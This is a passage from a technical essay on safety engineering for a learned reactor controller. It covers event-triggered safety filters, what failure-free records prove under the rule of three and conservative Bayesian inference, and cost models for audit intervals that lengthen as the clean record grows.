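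Ogri and colleagues use a safety margin instead. They define a residual, r, which is zero or negative when an action meets the barrier condition under the worst disturbance. The filter accepts a new action only if r is at most −δ. Let a be the fastest rate at which r can rise for the action in use, and b the fastest rate for the new action. The margin must satisfy

(a + b)T + κ < δ < δ_feas

The term bT covers the change while the new action waits to take effect. The term aT covers the change during the next delay, when that action will still be in effect while its replacement waits. The term κ is a small allowance for the trigger. The upper limit, δ_feas, is the largest margin that at least one available action can meet from each safe state.

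The trigger starts a calculation when a running total reaches its threshold. This total begins to grow when r rises above −aT − κ, and it reaches the threshold before r reaches −aT. Even at its fastest, r then needs at least T seconds to reach zero, and by then the new action has taken effect. A second running total starts a calculation when the action in use differs too much from the desired action. The word "neuromorphic" in the title refers to these totals, which imitate the way a nerve cell builds up charge and fires.

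Ogri and colleagues tested the filter in a 120-second simulation of a spacecraft approaching a target, with T set to 0.05 seconds. They compared it with two filters that started a calculation every 0.05 seconds, one with the safety margin and one without.

| Method | Solver calls | Largest r (should not exceed 0) | Smallest h |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0.358 | −0.606 |
| Periodic, no margin | 2,401 | 0.0041 | 0.00001 |
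| Periodic, with margin | 2,401 | −0.0116 | 0.00001 |
| Triggered, with margin | 142 | −0.0056 | 0.00001 |

The triggered filter made 94.1% fewer solver calls than either periodic filter and always met the barrier condition, though its smallest margin was about half that of the periodic filter with the same δ. The periodic filter without a margin ran as often as the other periodic filter but broke the condition for a time, although the spacecraft stayed in the safe set. The smallest h does not help to compare the three filters, because it is the value at which the simulation started.

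The design could tolerate only a slightly slower computer. With a and b both about 0.134, κ equal to 0.001, and δ_feas about 0.0163, the condition on δ cannot be met once T reaches about 0.057 seconds, 14% more than the delay in the test. Likewise, a slow enough calculation leaves no permissible interval under the reactor's ceiling.

The result is encouraging for saving computing, but it does not support basing the schedule on a good record. The trigger saved solver calls by monitoring the spacecraft's state, which the simulation checked every 0.0025 seconds. Only 4 of the 142 calls were for safety. A year of successful flights would not change a, b or T. The test also covered only one simulated approach, with a linear model. Ogri and colleagues assume exact measurements, a known limit on computing time and enough control power to meet the margin, and they note that the reduction in solver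 calls is specific to this flight path, disturbance and tuning.

### When a separate guard stays in place

The calculation changes if the operator reduces only the number of audit simulations. Suppose a temperature switch, independent of both the learned controller and the simulation computer, starts emergency cooling at 108 °C. If it acts promptly, the temperature peaks at 118 °C no matter how long ago the last audit was. The time the reactor takes to overheat then doesn't limit the audit interval.

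The ceiling still applies to the guard. If the reactor is just below 108 °C at one reading, the switch must take its next reading within 2 minutes, before the temperature passes 110 °C. An ordinary temperature switch can easily do this with very little computing.

The temperature switch protects only against overheating. If a wrong action could also cause excessive pressure without much heating, the plant needs a pressure guard too. Without one, it still relies on simulations to guard against that danger, so the time between them has an upper limit. There is also a limit whenever the temperature switch is out of service. At 95 °C, the operator would then have to go back to running simulations at most 14 minutes apart, or hand the reactor to the fallback controller until the switch works again.

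With a working guard, how long the process can safely go between audits depends on how likely the controller is to have a hidden fault and how likely the guard is to fail when that fault appears. A record without failures gives some evidence about the controller, but if the temperature never reached 108 °C, it gives no evidence about whether the switch would have worked.

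## What a record without failures shows about a learned controller

A year without a dangerous failure is good evidence that the reactor's learned controller does not fail every month, but weak evidence that it will not fail once in ten years. A plant where a failure could kill people needs assurance about much rarer events than that. This matters for any schedule that reduces checks over time, because the operator comes to rely more on the record.

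### The rule of three

Suppose that the controller has a constant failure rate of λ dangerous failures per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without one is

e^(−λT)

If λ is high, a long clean record would take extraordinary luck. By convention, statisticians reject any rate at which a record this good would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate they cannot reject satisfies e^(−λT) = 0.05, which gives

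λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

After a year (8,760 hours) without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate of the reactor's controller at 3 / 8,760 = 0.00034 per hour, or three failures a year. The bound is this high because even a controller that failed once a year on average would have a 37% chance of going a year without a failure.

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The same arithmetic works for equipment that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown system, if engineers count demands instead of hours. For example, handling 4,602 demands without failing supports 99% confidence that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, 2011).

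### Why operation alone cannot show very low failure rates

If the reactor's owner wants at most one dangerous failure in 1,000 years, the rule of three requires 3,000 years of operation without one. A company running the same controller in 60 reactors would need 50 years to accumulate that record.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) found the same problem with self-driving cars. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, its developer would need 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate). It concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence, because the fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive the required distances.

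Aviation has stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a single copy on test would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one. Butler and Finelli include industrial-plant control among the applications where lives depend on software.

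Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, ask instead how long the software will keep working. Their answer depends on the prior, the probabilities that an assessor assigns to possible failure rates before counting any operating evidence. For an assessor who starts with no opinion about the rate, the probability of another t hours without failure after t₀ clean hours is

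t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After one clean year, the reactor therefore has an even chance of another. The assessor can be 95% confident of avoiding failure only for the next 19 days. A stronger prior would support a longer period, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor who tests for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million hours without failure essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

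Simulated operation accumulates faster than real operation. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input per hour needs 32 years of testing to meet the same target if each test takes a tenth of a second. They warn that slower systems usually take longer to test per input, and that someone also has to check whether each output was correct. The reactor is slow enough to benefit. At 2 seconds of processor time per simulated minute, 100 cores could simulate 3,000 years of operation in one year, as much as the owner's target requires.

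Those simulated years are evidence about the failure rate only if the simulated plant behaves like the real one and dangerous conditions occur as often in the simulation as in reality. To support a claimed rate of one failure in 1,000 years, engineers would have to know how the plant behaves in conditions that almost never occur. Audit simulations can still reveal more common faults.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of safety software, most strongly at its highest safety level, but states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The tests also assume that nothing about the system or its use changes, which is normally wrong. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list exchange, argued that the calculation is still useful, because if the evidence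 is too thin even under that assumption, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

Operating evidence is more useful when the reliability target is modest. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, the computer system that protects the reactor was originally supposed to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recount that experts could not agree whether the evidence supported this figure. A review then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the plant also had a simpler, hardware-only protection system. Statistical tests later supported the relaxed figure with high confidence. The independent temperature switch in the invented reactor has a similar role, so a more reliable switch reduces what the operator has to prove about the learned controller.

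### Claiming less, for a limited time

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) accepts that operation cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. It instead proposes claiming a probability of no failure over a limited period, such as the next year. That is enough for an owner who decides every year whether to continue. If the year passes without a failure, the longer record supports a claim about a longer period. The confidence horizon is the amount of future operation for which the assessor can justify the required probability of no failure.

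The calculation builds on *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013). The assessor first states a probability, P, that the system has no dangerous faults and so will not cause a dangerous failure however long it runs. With probability 1 − P, the system does have a fault, but the assessor does not have to say how often it causes failures. The method uses the failure rate that gives the most pessimistic forecast. This is conservative Bayesian inference, where "Bayesian" means that the assessor updates a prior as evidence arrives.

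Bishop and colleagues count demands, such as car journeys. In hours, with a clean past of T and a future of t, the probability of no failure is

[P + (1 − P)e^(−λ(T + t))] / [P + (1 − P)e^(−λT)]

The numerator is the probability that both past and future are clean, and the denominator is the probability that the past is clean. Suppose P is 0.82 and the reactor has run for one clean year. The table shows how the forecast for the second year depends on the failure rate that a fault would cause.

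| Failures per year if there is a fault | Chance of a clean first year with the fault | Probability of a fault after the clean year | Chance that the fault causes a failure in the second year | Overall chance of a failure in the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 17% | 10% | 1.6% |
| 0.74 | 48% | 9.5% | 52% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.1% | 95% | 1.0% |

If a controller has run for a year without failing, a fault that causes three failures a year would almost certainly have shown up already. A fault that causes one failure in ten years could easily have gone unnoticed, but it probably won't cause a failure next year either. With a prior probability of 0.82 that the controller has no fault, the chance of a failure in the second year is at most 5%, which it reaches if a fault would cause 0.74 failures a year. That prior therefore supports 95% confidence that the controller will run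 without failure for as long again as it already has.

Bishop and colleagues calculate the prior needed for other horizons:

| Prior probability of no dangerous faults | 95% confidence horizon, as a multiple of the clean record | Horizon after one clean year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 10 weeks |
| 0.82 | 1 | 1 year |
| 0.88 | 2 | 2 years |
| 0.92 | 5 | 5 years |
| 0.93 | 10 | 10 years |
| 0.95 | 100 | 100 years |

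Raising the prior from 0.92 to 0.95 extends the horizon from 5 years to 100, although nobody could reliably tell the two probabilities apart. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that confidence in a future much longer than the past has to come mainly from the prior. The prior also matters at shorter horizons. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which assumes no initial opinion, a year without failures supports 95% confidence for 19 days, while with a prior of 0.82 it supports the same confidence for a full year.

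The horizon is measured in total operation, so adding reactors uses it up faster. If a company adds reactors with the same controller at a constant rate, a horizon of five times the past operation lasts √(5 + 1) − 1 ≈ 1.45 times as many calendar years as the past operation took. After one year without failures, that is about 17 months instead of the five years it would last with a fixed number of reactors.

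### Whether a learned controller can justify the prior

A prior probability of 0.82 or 0.92 that a learned controller has no dangerous faults is hard to defend. Bishop and colleagues consider it plausible that a very simple system has none, but not generally plausible for a car's control functions, which are complex and depend heavily on machine learning. They suggest basing the claim on a simple safety monitor instead, especially for vehicles that do limited tasks in a controlled environment such as a mine or a factory.

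The reactor's equivalent is the temperature switch with its emergency cooling. Engineers might reasonably be 92% confident that these have no dangerous design fault. A clean record would then support a claim about the reactor with that protection. It could help to justify fewer audits, because the switch and cooling stay in place, but it would not justify removing or weakening them. The engineers also could not rely on the switch's good record with an older, hand-written controller. Bishop and colleagues point out that a monitor's effectiveness depends on the system it protects, and a learned controller may cause types of problems that the old one never did.

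The assessor could also make a weaker claim about the controller itself, for example an 82% probability that it fails at most once in 1,000 years. Over the next year, such rare failures would add at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk, so the table would still be nearly right, though it would be less accurate over longer periods. The method also cannot improve on the assessor's initial bound. If that bound is 1 failure in 1,000 demands, it will stay there even after a billion demands without a failure. Engineers would need other evidence, such as more extensive simulation, to justify a lower bound.

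Any of these priors needs evidence, and *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) explains why it is hard to get. Nobody expects well-made safety software to fail in operation or its final checks to reveal faults, so researchers can't test a development standard by counting how many failures or faults it prevents. As examples of badly misplaced confidence, Bishop and colleagues cite the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket.

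A small doubt about a safety claim can add more risk than the claimed failure rate. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) describes engineers who are 99% confident that a system fails at most once in a billion demands. If they are wrong, it might fail once in 1,000. Allowing for that 1% chance, the risk on the next demand could be as high as 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Failure-free operation reduces this worst case slowly. For example, with 80% confidence in a rate of 1 in 100,000, it takes 1,000 demands without a failure to bring the worst case down to 1 in 10,000.

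### Conditions for using the record

The calculation assumes that the system and its use stay the same during the record and over the future period the calculation covers. Retraining the controller or changing the feedstock breaks this assumption, unless engineers can show that the change did not make the reactor less safe.

The conditions in the record must also be representative of future conditions. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict safety in winter. For the reactor, summer is the harder season because its cooling water is warmest then, so a clean record from October to April would provide little evidence about safety in July. Likewise, a failure-free record from the explored region of the engine test bench could not have supported Bedei and colleagues' move into an unexplored region.

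A less obvious assumption is that each hour or demand gives new evidence. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, modelled an assessor who doubts this for a car's safety monitor. As the clean record grew, the assessor's worst-case confidence rose at first, then fell and eventually approached zero. A very long clean run can also result from easy conditions, such as three years of unusually uniform feedstock. An operator who has any such doubt should check that the record covers varied conditions as well as a long period.

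### What one failure does to the claim

A single dangerous failure reduces the confidence calculated by Bishop and colleagues' method to zero. The failure proves that the system has a fault, which rules out the fault-free part of the prior. The assessor never set a limit on how often a faulty system fails, so the most pessimistic assumption is that it will fail almost every time.

Bishop and colleagues defend this result for a system's early life. If a car should have less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 kilometres is a very strong warning. The method becomes unsuitable later, because even an acceptable system will eventually fail. At a rate of one failure per 1,000 reactor-years, there is a 10% chance of at least one failure in the first 100 reactor-years, which a company with 60 reactors would reach in 20 months.

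The classical bound changes less after a failure. One failure raises it from 3/T to about 4.7/T, and two raise it to 6.3/T. The bound still holds after a failure because it does not assume the system is fault-free, but it is weak even without failures.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the conservative method to records that contain failures. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into ranges and says how likely each is. The method then uses the most pessimistic value within each range. In one example, the assessor wants 99% confidence that software will handle its next 46 demands. The table compares the number of demands the conservative method needs, including failed ones, with the number needed under a standard prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely.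 The conservative method uses only three ranges from that prior, with boundaries at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000.

| Failures in the record | Demands needed with the full prior | Demands needed with the conservative method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 5 | 27,734 | 147,800 |

Confidence can therefore recover after a failure, but only if the assessor had reason beforehand to think that the software might be very reliable without being perfect. If the prior allows only for perfect software and software of unknown quality, confidence stays at zero however long the later record is. Confidence also cannot recover if the range for "very reliable" is too wide, and in this example the upper boundary can be no higher than about 1 in 4,600.

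The results apply to software that acts on demand, so they are more relevant to the reactor's emergency shutdown than to its learned controller. Salako and Muhammad expect similar results for software that runs continuously, but caution that the details could differ.

Salako and Muhammad note that repairing the fault and starting a new record is less cautious than it seems. It is safer to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count and assume that the repair changed nothing.

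### What counts as a failure

All these calculations depend on what the operator counts as a failure. For cars, Bishop and colleagues list several possibilities: fatal accidents, all accidents, departures from a set safety envelope, and any failure that analysis shows could cause an accident. Safety engineers would usually prefer to count everything that could have caused an accident, but the available logs may contain only serious accidents. The reactor's operator could count only temperatures above 120 °C, or also count dangerous actions that a check or the temperature switch stopped.

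Averted failures must count against the controller when the decision is whether to check it less often. Suppose that checks stopped four dangerous actions in a year and the reactor never went above 105 °C. The reactor with these checks had no failures, which gives an upper bound of three a year, but the controller itself had four, which gives an upper bound of about nine. With fewer checks, some of those four actions could have continued unnoticed. As on the engine test bench, a log that recorded only damage would not include these interventions.

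Engineers can't always tell whether an intervention averted a failure. If emergency cooling starts and the reactor stays safe, the cooling may have prevented an accident, or the temperature may have been about to fall anyway. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper describes how to investigate such cases for cars. Analysts use the data logged before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it, including how other road users might have reacted. For the reactor, engineers could restart the simulation from the last readings before the cooling began and leave the learned controller in charge. They would count a controller failure if the simulated temperature passes 120 °C, and a false alarm by the checker if it doesn't.

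How much a record without failures shows about a learned controller depends on the accuracy of the simulation. Salako and Muhammad's statistics do not allow for mistakes in judging whether the controller failed. A cautious operator would count doubtful cases as controller failures.

### How checking less often weakens the record

The rule of three assumes that the operator notices every failure. If the checks catch only a share d of them, the operator sees failures at a rate of dλ. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−dλT), and the upper bound becomes

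3 / (dT)

If the checks catch half of all failures, a clean year is worth only six months.

A temperature above 120 °C would be hard to miss, so d is close to 1 for actual overheating. It can be much lower for dangerous actions that cause no harm. Suppose that the controller sometimes chooses a valve setting that would eventually overheat the reactor, but corrects it after two minutes. A check every 10 minutes has a 20% chance of falling within those two minutes. With the temperature switch in place, the operator might reduce the checks to one an hour, and the chance would fall to 1 in 30. A clean year would then give these upper bounds:

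| Check interval | Share of lapses caught | Upper bound after one clean year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20% | 15 lapses a year |
| 1 hour | 3.3% | 90 lapses a year |

In a report to management, both records would show a full year of operation with no failed checks. But the controller with hourly checks could be lapsing every four days.

When checks become less frequent, the evidence grows more slowly than the operating time. Each period adds evidence equal to its length multiplied by its value of d. If the operator checks every 10 minutes in the first year and hourly in the second, the second year adds a sixth as much evidence as the first. The upper bound after two clean years is 13 lapses a year, compared with 7.5 if the operator had kept the 10-minute interval. An operator who lengthens the interval based on calendar time alone will overestimate what the record supports, and the error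 grows with each extension.

The operator also has to estimate d, for example by introducing known faults into a simulated controller, as the *EAST* test program does for robots, and counting how many the normal checks catch. This works well only if the unknown faults resemble the known ones. Faults that engineers did not think of may be harder to detect, so the true d could be lower than the estimate.

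A fault must also cause a failure before any check on the controller's actions can detect it. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, study a related quantity called testability, which is how likely a faulty program is to fail when tested. The higher the testability, the more strongly tests without failures suggest that the program has no faults. If the process runs at 95 °C all year, a fault that appears only at 105 °C can't cause a failure, so even continuous checking would not find it.

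### Why the log needs detail

A log can record every failure and still omit information the operator will need. A checker can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a real danger or intervene when there is none. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper compares an assessor who knows which kind occurred with one who knows only the total number of mistakes. Both assessors use conservative Bayesian inference, so each draws the most pessimistic conclusion their information allows.

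While the record was clean, both assessors needed the same number of correct decisions to reach 95% confidence, so the missing detail made no difference until the first mistake. In one example, the checker made its first mistake after about 900 billion correct decisions. The assessor with the coarse log then needed roughly 10 billion more to regain 95% confidence, while the assessor with the detailed log needed about 10 trillion. With a weaker prior, the assessor with the detailed log could never regain it.

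More information led to less confidence because the kind of mistake can be evidence. If a good checker would almost never make a certain kind of mistake, then seeing one suggests that the checker is not good. An assessor who does not know the kind of mistake cannot draw this conclusion, so the calculation is too optimistic even though every step was cautious.

The example uses extreme targets for a car's safety monitor, allowing about one mistake in ten billion decisions, so its numbers do not transfer to a reactor. The remedy still applies, so if the log does not show which kinds of mistake occurred, the assessor should repeat the calculation for every possible combination and use the lowest confidence.

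For each check from the first day on, the reactor's log should contain the sensor readings, the version of the controller, the proposed action, the checker's decision and what happened next. This information may be impossible to reconstruct after the first failure, so it is worth storing even if a clean record makes it seem unnecessary.

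## How to calculate a check interval that grows with the record

If an independent temperature switch protects the reactor, the operator can set the interval between audit simulations by weighing the cost of an audit against the harm an unnoticed fault would do. This does not work for guard checks, because their interval is limited by how fast the reactor can overheat, whatever the checks cost.

### The cost model

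The calculation needs three quantities: the cost of an audit, c; the hourly cost of an undetected fault, C; and the average number of new faults per hour, λ. A trained controller does not wear out, but a fault can arise when the plant changes, for example when deposits in the cooling pipes make the controller's usual valve settings too weak.

Audits that run every τ hours cost c/τ per hour. A fault is equally likely to arise at any moment between two audits, so it goes unnoticed for τ/2 hours on average. The total cost per hour is therefore

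c/τ + Cλτ/2

A shorter interval raises the first term, and a longer one raises the second. At the cheapest interval the derivative, −c/τ² + Cλ/2, is zero, which gives

τ = √(2c/(Cλ))

Suppose an audit costs €1 and an unnoticed fault costs €1,000 an hour. The €1,000 is an average over mostly uneventful hours, and would be right if the fault triggered the temperature switch once every 100 hours, the switch failed on 1 in 1,000 of those occasions, and the resulting accident cost €100 million. If a new fault arises every 100 hours on average, the best interval between audits is 0.447 hours, or about 27 minutes. At that interval, audits and unnoticed faults each cost €2.24 an hour on average.

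The operator doesn't need precise inputs. If the switch were ten times less reliable, C would rise to €10,000, but the interval would only shrink to about a third, or 8.5 minutes. An interval twice or half as long as the best one adds 25% to the total cost, but one ten times too long makes the cost five times as high.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, derive a similar square-root formula for companies that evaluate an AI agent after deployment. They use the speed at which the agent's reliability drifts instead of a fault rate. They also prove that an evaluation has no value if no repair can follow it. The reactor's formula likewise assumes that the operator can act on a failed audit, for instance by retraining the controller or handing the reactor to the fallback.

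### When intervals should grow, stay equal or shrink

The idea goes back to an inspection model that Barlow, Hunter and Proschan published in 1963. Such models deal with equipment whose failures stay hidden until somebody tests it, such as standby generators and stored missiles, so using one for a learned controller is an analogy. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, call the 1963 result the most famous in the field and list its assumptions: every inspection is instantaneous, finds any failure and does no damage, and the calculation ends when an inspection finds the first failure.

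In that model the inspection times T₁, T₂ and so on need not be evenly spaced. The schedule with the lowest expected cost satisfies

Tₖ₊₁ − Tₖ = [F(Tₖ) − F(Tₖ₋₁)] / f(Tₖ) − c/C

where F(t) is the probability that the failure has happened by time t, and f is its probability density. An engineer guesses the first inspection time, calculates the others from it, and corrects the guess if the later intervals come out growing or negative.

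That procedure works for equipment that wears out, where the best intervals get shorter with age. The textbook chapter *Inspection Policies* gives an example in which the failure rate rises in proportion to age. The first inspection comes after about 206 time units, the second 102 units later, and by the fourteenth the gap is 47. If the failure rate is constant, the best intervals are equal. The exact interval then solves e^(λτ) − 1 − λτ = λc/C. For the reactor, it differs from the square-root formula's result by about one second.

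The 1963 procedure can't produce a growing schedule, because it treats growing intervals as a sign of a bad first guess. Keller's 1974 paper, *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, has a more flexible method. It replaces the separate inspection times with a smooth density of checks per hour, n(t). If h(t) is the failure rate at time t, given no failure so far, the best density is

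n(t) = √(C h(t) / 2c)

The interval at time t is roughly 1/n(t), which is the square-root formula with h(t) in place of λ. Intervals should therefore shrink when the failure rate rises, stay equal when it is constant, and grow when it falls. In Kaio and Osaki's test on equipment that wears out, a schedule from their version of this approximation cost only 0.5% more than the exact optimum.

### Why a clean record lengthens the interval

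The operator doesn't know the true failure rate of the reactor's controller, but a clean record makes high rates less plausible. The rate the operator should expect therefore falls, even if the true rate stays the same.

Strigini (2025) gives an example with new airliner models. Suppose that 90% of them have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, and the other 10% have a 1 in 100 chance. Because a new model might be one of the bad ones, its expected risk is at first about 1 in 1,000 per flight. A bad model would almost certainly have an accident within 1,000 flights, so after 1,000 flights without one, the expected risk falls to about 1.5 in 10 million, even though the aircraft have not become safer.

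Barlow's *A Bayes Explanation of an Apparent Failure Rate Paradox* (1985) showed that this happens with any prior, as long as the true rate is constant. Mi's *A new explanation of decreasing failure rate of a mixture of exponentials* (1998) explains it without a prior. In a mixed population, items with high failure rates fail first, so items with low rates make up a growing share of the survivors.

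To calculate how fast the interval should grow, the operator needs a specific prior. A common choice is the gamma distribution. For instance, *A New Decision Theoretic Sampling Plan for Exponential Distribution under Type-I Censoring* (2018) uses it to decide whether to accept a batch of items after a life test. Its density is

π(λ) = (bᵃ / Γ(a)) λᵃ⁻¹ e^(−bλ)

where Γ(a) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The mean of this distribution is a/b. Multiplying the density by e^(−λt), the chance of t clean hours, changes e^(−bλ) into e^(−(b+t)λ) and leaves the rest of its shape alone, so the result is another gamma distribution, with b + t in place of b. The expected rate after t clean hours is then

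a / (b + t)

and the interval becomes

τ = √(2c(b + t) / (Ca))

The prior works like an imaginary earlier record of *a* faults in *b* hours. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 100, the reactor's operator starts as if the controller had developed one fault in its first 100 hours.

| Clean hours | Expected fault rate | Audit interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 hours | 27 minutes |
| 300 | 1 in 400 hours | 54 minutes |
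| 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 hours | 4.5 hours |

Each doubling of the interval requires b + t to quadruple, so growth slows down. Over a clean year of 8,760 hours, adding up the density of checks gives

√(C a / 2c) × 2(√(b + 8,760) − √b) ≈ 3,760 audits

compared with about 19,600 at the starting interval. The operator can write out this schedule on the first day, because it depends only on the number of clean hours until an audit finds something.

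The reduction of about 80% exaggerates the benefit, since 27 minutes would be a poor fixed interval for a whole year. When costs are averaged over the prior, the best fixed interval up to the first fault or the end of the year is 57 minutes, and the growing schedule costs only 15% less than checking at that interval. An operator who finds a changing interval hard to manage loses fairly little by checking every 57 minutes instead.

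### How far the result depends on the prior

The table shows the audit interval for five priors, with c and C unchanged.

| a | b (hours) | At the start | After 300 clean hours | After one clean year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8.5 minutes | 47 minutes | 4.2 hours |
| 1 | 100 | 27 minutes | 54 minutes | 4.2 hours |
| 1 | 1,000 | 85 minutes | 97 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| 0.1 | 10 | 27 minutes | 2.5 hours | 13 hours |
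| 10 | 1,000 | 27 minutes | 31 minutes | 84 minutes |

When a is fixed at 1, the interval's early growth depends almost entirely on b. In the first 300 hours, the interval grows more than fivefold if b is 10, but by only 14% if b is 1,000. After a year, the three schedules give almost the same interval.

The choice of a matters however long the record is. The last two rows start with the same expected rate as the worked example, one fault in 100 hours, and so with the same 27-minute interval. After a clean year, the audit interval is 13 hours in one row and 84 minutes in the other. The difference comes from how much probability each prior gives to extremely low rates, which a year of operation can't test. With a gamma prior, the expected rate also keeps falling towards zero as the clean record grows. In Strigini's airliner example, the expected rate can't fall below the rate for the good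 models. Similarly, if engineers think that no controller of this kind could have fewer than one fault per 1,000 hours, the interval should never exceed 85 minutes.

Changing C moves the whole schedule up or down without changing its rate of growth:

| Cost of an unnoticed fault per hour | Interval at the start | After one clean year | Audits in a clean year |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 85 minutes | 13 hours | 1,190 |
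| €1,000 | 27 minutes | 4.2 hours | 3,760 |
| €10,000 | 8.5 minutes | 80 minutes | 11,900 |

Lengthening the interval too early may do little harm. Suppose the true rate is one fault in 100 hours, but the controller happens to run its first 300 hours without a fault, which has a 5% chance. The operator then audits every 54 minutes instead of every 27, and the expected cost is 25% above the minimum. The error grows if the luck continues, but that becomes very unlikely.

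A schedule can do much worse if the assumed rates are far from the real ones. *ERRAND* (2026) tested this for AI agents that store facts about software tools and must recheck them as the tools change. One policy followed a calendar based on published estimates of how quickly such facts become outdated. It scored 68.3% when the tools changed slowly, but 46.7% when they changed ten times as fast, well below the 62.5% of a policy that rechecked eagerly. A method that estimated the rate of change as it went along stayed between 66.5% and 69.7%. The test involved stored facts rather than reactor faults, but the reactor's schedule is also a calendar based on assumed rates.

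The best source for a and b is a real record. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026) starts with a gamma prior and updates it with the times between failures during normal operation. Each failure adds 1 to a, and the elapsed time adds to b. If audits found three faults in the controller's 300-hour trial, the operator could add 3 to a and 300 to b, provided the trial resembled normal operation. An operator who can't defend any prior could use the schedule in Keller's paper that limits the worst-case cost when the probability of failure is unknown.

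A clean year should also make the operator doubt the prior. With a = 1 and b = 100, the chance of 8,760 hours without a fault is 100/8,860, or about 1 in 89. The controller may be better than expected, or the audits may be unable to find its faults. Before accepting a four-hour interval, the operator should test the audits on a controller with known faults.

### Other rules that produce growing intervals

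*FastHarness* (2026) gives a rule for learned robot controllers that lengthens the interval much more quickly. A reviewer examines some of the short bursts of actions that a robot takes during each stage of a task. The interval between reviews depends on how many bursts have been reviewed and on a cautious lower estimate of the share that succeeded. If all reviews succeed, the interval is 3 bursts after two reviews and 50 after ten, then levels off at about 114. Random audits continue in between, and a change of stage or a warning triggers an earlier review. The formula includes no penalty for a missed error, so the designers had to build in caution through its constants. Growth that fast would be hard to justify for the reactor, where ten clean audits at the starting interval cover less than five hours.

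Intervals can also grow because each check takes longer than the last, regardless of how much the system is trusted. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) considers a person who reviews an AI system's work, where each review covers everything produced so far. Even if the work goes off course at the same rate throughout, the most efficient plan puts the early reviews close together and the later ones further apart. A reactor audit that replays the entire operating log would also take longer each time, but an audit that tests the present controller on a fixed set of scenarios would not.

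### Review dates spaced by the confidence horizon

An operator could instead space reviews by the confidence horizon, the period for which a clean record supports a stated probability of no mishap. Bishop and colleagues use a horizon of five times the past operation in their examples. If the reactor is first reviewed after 100 clean hours and then at the end of each horizon, the reviews fall at 100, 600, 3,600 and 21,600 hours. Total operation grows sixfold between reviews, and the last gap is more than two years. In another of their examples, vehicles have a planned life of 30 years. After five years without a mishap, the horizon covers the remaining 25, so a schedule based on it would contain no further reviews.

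The horizon limits the chance of a mishap over a period but doesn't take into account how long a fault would stay hidden or how little an audit costs. Take the 18,000 hours between the last two reviews, and suppose that there is a 5% chance that a latent fault arises during them. Without audits, it would go unnoticed for 9,000 hours on average, so the expected cost is

0.05 × 9,000 × €1,000 = €450,000

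At that low rate, the square-root formula gives an audit every 27 hours. Audits and undetected faults together would cost about €1,300 over the period. Even if the horizon's optimistic figure is right, auditing roughly once a day makes sense.

The horizon and the worked schedule also use very different priors. The horizon depends on a 0.92 prior probability of no dangerous faults, whereas the schedule's gamma prior gives zero probability to a fault rate of exactly zero. With a = 1 and b = 100, the gamma prior gives an 83% chance of a new fault in those 18,000 hours. The two figures need not match, because the horizon counts mishaps and the schedule counts latent faults, but an operator who uses both should be able to explain such a large difference.

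Stopping the audits would also weaken the record the next horizon depends on. Strigini says surprise-free operation rightly reassures people when it happens "under strict monitoring". Management can use the horizon to decide when to review whether the controller should keep running, while audits continue at the interval the cost model gives.

### Where the model fails

The term Cλτ/2 assumes that harm builds up with the time a fault stays unnoticed. If a fault does all its harm the moment it arises, more frequent audits don't reduce that harm, and the process needs a guard that acts before the harm occurs. The cost per hour, C, can also change with conditions. If weak cooling is ten times as dangerous in July as in January, the operator should use the higher C in July, which cuts the interval to about a third.

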